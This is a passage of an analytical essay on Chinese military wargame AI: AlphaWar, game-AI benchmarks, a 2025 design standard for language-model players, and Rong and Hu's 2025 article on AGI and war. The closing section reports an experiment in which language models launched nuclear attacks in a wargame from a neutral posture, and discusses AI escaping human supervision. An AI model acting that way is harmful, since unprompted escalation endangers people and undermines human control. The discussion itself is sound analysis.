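Kania's 2019 article presents the AI Blue Force as an example of what Hu was exploring, not as a finished system. Xie (謝) reports that by 2021 the Chinese company behind the wargame *Mozi: Future Commander* was advertising the game for research on an intelligent Blue Force. DARPA had a similar project, COMBAT, in which an AI would command a brigade-sized enemy against American soldiers, learn their habits and surprise them.

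Both armies were trying to stop relying on scripted opponents, for which experts had to list in advance what the computer's side should do in each situation. However long the list was, players eventually did something it didn't cover.

AlphaWar, a later program from the Institute of Automation, came closer to what Hu wanted. It learned partly from examples and partly by playing against itself. In 2020 it played professional wargamers, and Yin and colleagues report that it passed a Turing test, meaning people could not tell it from a human player. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that some of the strategists it fooled had played many rounds with or against it. It still trailed the best humans at coordinating units and using weapons.

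For somebody who thought the crux of wargaming was simulating human behaviour, this matters more than Prophet's seven-to-one result. But passing for a Chinese wargamer doesn't show that a program can fight like an American admiral. NDU has plenty of people who can judge whether a program plays like a Chinese wargamer, but its evidence about how American admirals fight must come mostly from histories, published doctrine and intelligence reports.

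### Why cognition was the hard part

Hu's 2017 paper on AlphaGo summed up the difficulties of wargaming in five short phrases, which Yin and colleagues quote. A wargame has to turn the false into the true, the coarse into the fine, the dead into the living, the static into the moving and nothing into something. These phrases are closer to slogans than specifications, but they describe the same gap. The paper also observed that understanding a situation means different things at different levels of command. A company commander needs to know whether there is a gun behind the next hill, while a theatre commander needs to know whether the attack in the north is the main one.

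Four years later Hu and Qi centred their plan for the next generation of systems on cognition. They argued that wargaming is bound to become intelligent and that modelling cognition is the most distinctive feature of an intelligent system.

A commander is harder to simulate than a weapon. Engineers can measure a missile's range and accuracy at a test site and put the figures into a simulation. But a simulated commander needs beliefs, some of them false, and a way of acting on them. Two competent officers with the same map may make different choices, so there is often no single right answer to check the model against.

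Hu and Qi proposed upgrading the existing system instead of starting again. They wanted to change the models, the system's design, its testing and what they call the "wargaming ecology", which presumably means the people, data and software around it. Testing may be the most difficult to change, because a model of a mind can look convincing even when it is wrong.

Other papers in the same journal discussed related problems. Si and Wang (2021), in *Challenges and Reflection on Next-generation Large-scale Computer Wargame System*, added the problems of integrating the software and of how people interact with it. Records of real decisions are scarce in strategic games, so Xi and Meng suggested generating artificial examples with two networks, one that produces them and one trained to tell them from real ones. They also wanted people to take part while the program learned. Artificial examples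 can enlarge a small collection, but they can't include a kind of decision that nobody has recorded or imagined.

### Harder games than Go

While Hu worked on wargames, AI researchers moved on to games with some of the features that Go lacks. Yin and colleagues, who finished their review of the field in 2021, compared the games as follows.

| Feature | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
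| Hidden information | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long series of decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No strategy that beats all others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several units that must cooperate | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance in combat, with high risk | No | No | No | Yes |

In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker, even though a poker player has to allow for about a thousand possible positions on average. StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, combines hidden information with thousands of decisions per game, compared with about 150 in Go. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's highest rank, Grandmaster, placing it above 99.8% of active players on the European server.

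AlphaStar also had to deal with strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again, without getting better. DeepMind kept the old versions as opponents so that new ones would still be trained to beat them. This required a lot of hardware, including more than 50,000 ordinary processors.

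Stratego is closer to the example of hidden enemy units. Each player arranges forty pieces whose ranks the other cannot see, and bluffing is a large part of the game. DeepMind's DeepNash reached human expert level in 2022. By then, hidden information was therefore a much smaller obstacle than it had seemed in 2016, at least where both players know what pieces exist and the rules don't change.

The problems in the last two rows of the table remained in 2021. StarCraft's designers balance its three races to give each a fair chance, but in a typical wargame one side may have better reconnaissance and the other more tanks. Training that treats the two sides alike therefore tends to neglect the weaker side. Yin and colleagues knew of no published work that had overcome either this imbalance or the role of chance. Two of the learning programs they describe had been tried only in simplified battles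 between equal forces, one of them in battles with just two tanks on each side.

Chance also makes learning slow. If one plan wins 60% of the time and another 50%, a program needs to play each nearly 400 times to have a good chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. A computer can do this overnight, but a headquarters at war gets only one attempt.

### Wargame AI in 2025 and 2026

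By 2025 wargames had spread well beyond NDU. China Central Television (2025) reported in December that this was the first year of large-scale wargame trials across the PLA and the paramilitary police. Twenty units and academies showed their games at a meeting in Xuchang, Henan province. Several Chinese systems, including one for strategy and campaigns, already contained AI opponents.

The Institute of Automation had meanwhile turned to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses wargames to test how well such models reason about strategy. The institute also led the drafting of *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a China Institute of Command and Control standard for wargame software that took effect on 27 November.

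The standard sets out how a language model can play. The system gives the model a written description and a simplified picture of the situation. The model replies with an order in ordinary language, and software turns that into a command naming a unit, an action and a target. The wargame checks whether the rules allow the command and works out the result. Language models can be slow to answer, so the design lets them respond asynchronously. Red, Blue and the game's director each receive their own view, with safeguards against leaks.

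This is a technical standard from an association, not an order from the CMC. A test and training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology helped draft it, but its stated uses are defence education, emergency drills and business games. It is good evidence of what Chinese developers expected to connect to their wargames, but weaker evidence of what the PLA had in its headquarters.

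Some obstacles that Hu and his colleagues faced in 2016 have shrunk. Deep Green needed software that could work out what a commander wanted. The 2025 standard treats turning a language model's written order into a command as a routine function, though it does not cover speech or sketches. The shortage of games to learn from is also less severe. The standard includes a mode that runs battles at high speed without a display, and it requires systems to store the moves of both human and machine players.

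張 points out that the PLA still has almost no data from real combat, whereas American sensors were collecting more than 22 terabytes a day, according to a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre. Much of that must be routine surveillance, so the figure overstates the American advantage, and no army has records of a war between China and the United States.

Situation understanding has improved too, at least in wargames. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable wargame situation prediction method based on heterogeneous graph neural networks*, trained a network to forecast how a wargame would develop. They report that the parts of the input it weighted most heavily matched the critical moments of decision. An officer could use these weights to check what a forecast is based on. Such a forecast is easier to test in a wargame than in a war, though, because the game's record shows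 where every unit was.

The CICC standard defines a "situation" as data that include the sides' intentions, but no software can supply the enemy's intentions. The human or AI player still has to infer them, which is the hardest part, and nobody knows how well today's models would do this against a real opponent trying to deceive them.

### Hu on artificial general intelligence

In January 2025 Hu returned to the subject in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a *PLA Daily* article written with Rong Ming, his co-author on Deep Green nine years earlier. Rong and Hu (2025) reject the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human in all areas, would merely improve existing weapons. They accept that cyberweapons had been somewhat overrated, but they argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any person, and that its largest effect would come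 from speeding up science and technology.

Rong and Hu don't expect better information to make war rational. AGI might reduce miscalculation, which some historians consider the cause of wars, but people would have little experience of using it and could not see how it reached its conclusions. They call this an "artificial intelligence fog", after the traditional fog of war. Accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

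Their most worrying argument is that if AGI makes attack much easier than defence, the best way to defend oneself may be to attack first.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Count certain victory as 1, certain defeat as 0 and continued peace as 0.9. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning. A country that strikes can expect 0.6, and one that waits can expect

0.9(1 − r) + 0.4r,

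where r is the chance that the other side is about to strike. Waiting is better unless r exceeds 60%. If AGI raises the first striker's chance of winning to 80%, the 0.4 becomes 0.2, and striking pays as soon as r exceeds about 14%. Neither country has become more aggressive, but a much smaller suspicion is now enough to start a war. The weak point of the argument is its premise, since AGI might help the defender as much as the attacker.

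An article in PLA Daily (2020) had already raised this worry in May 2020, warning that AI could weaken or even remove human supervision, leave the enemy less time to respond and so encourage pre-emption.

Rong and Hu then ask whether anyone could control such a machine. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a wargame even from a neutral posture. They think AGI would lose much of its power to deter if people kept the authority to fire, but that handing over this authority would make life and death depend on a machine with no stake in either. They conclude that AI "must remain subject to human control" and must be aligned with human values. They also see a role for it as a creative partner that widens an officer's tactical imagination.

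Their English translator notes that one of their reasons is odd. They want people in control because somebody might misuse AI in a moment of passion, but that sounds more like a reason to restrain people. They also don't explain how officers are supposed to supervise the system when Hinton's remark suggests they can't.

In 2016 Hu's main objection was that machines understood too little to command. By 2025 he was worried that they might become too capable for people to supervise. He still held at least part of the older objection, since he and Rong say that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war. They now also object on principle to outsourcing every ethical and political decision to a machine, though this doesn't show that Hu already held that view in 2016.

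The article is not official policy. It appeared on page 7, in a forum for military debate. Editors check such articles against the Party's positions, so its publication shows only that its views were acceptable to print. The translator found no follow-up on AGI in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using the Chinese language model DeepSeek. The demand for human control did recur in the December 2025 television report, where Wu Keyu of the National University of Defense Technology said that people must stay in the loop when planning operations. Wu wanted machines to help officers with complex problems while the officers kept their own insight and foresight, which is close to what Hu wanted in 2016.
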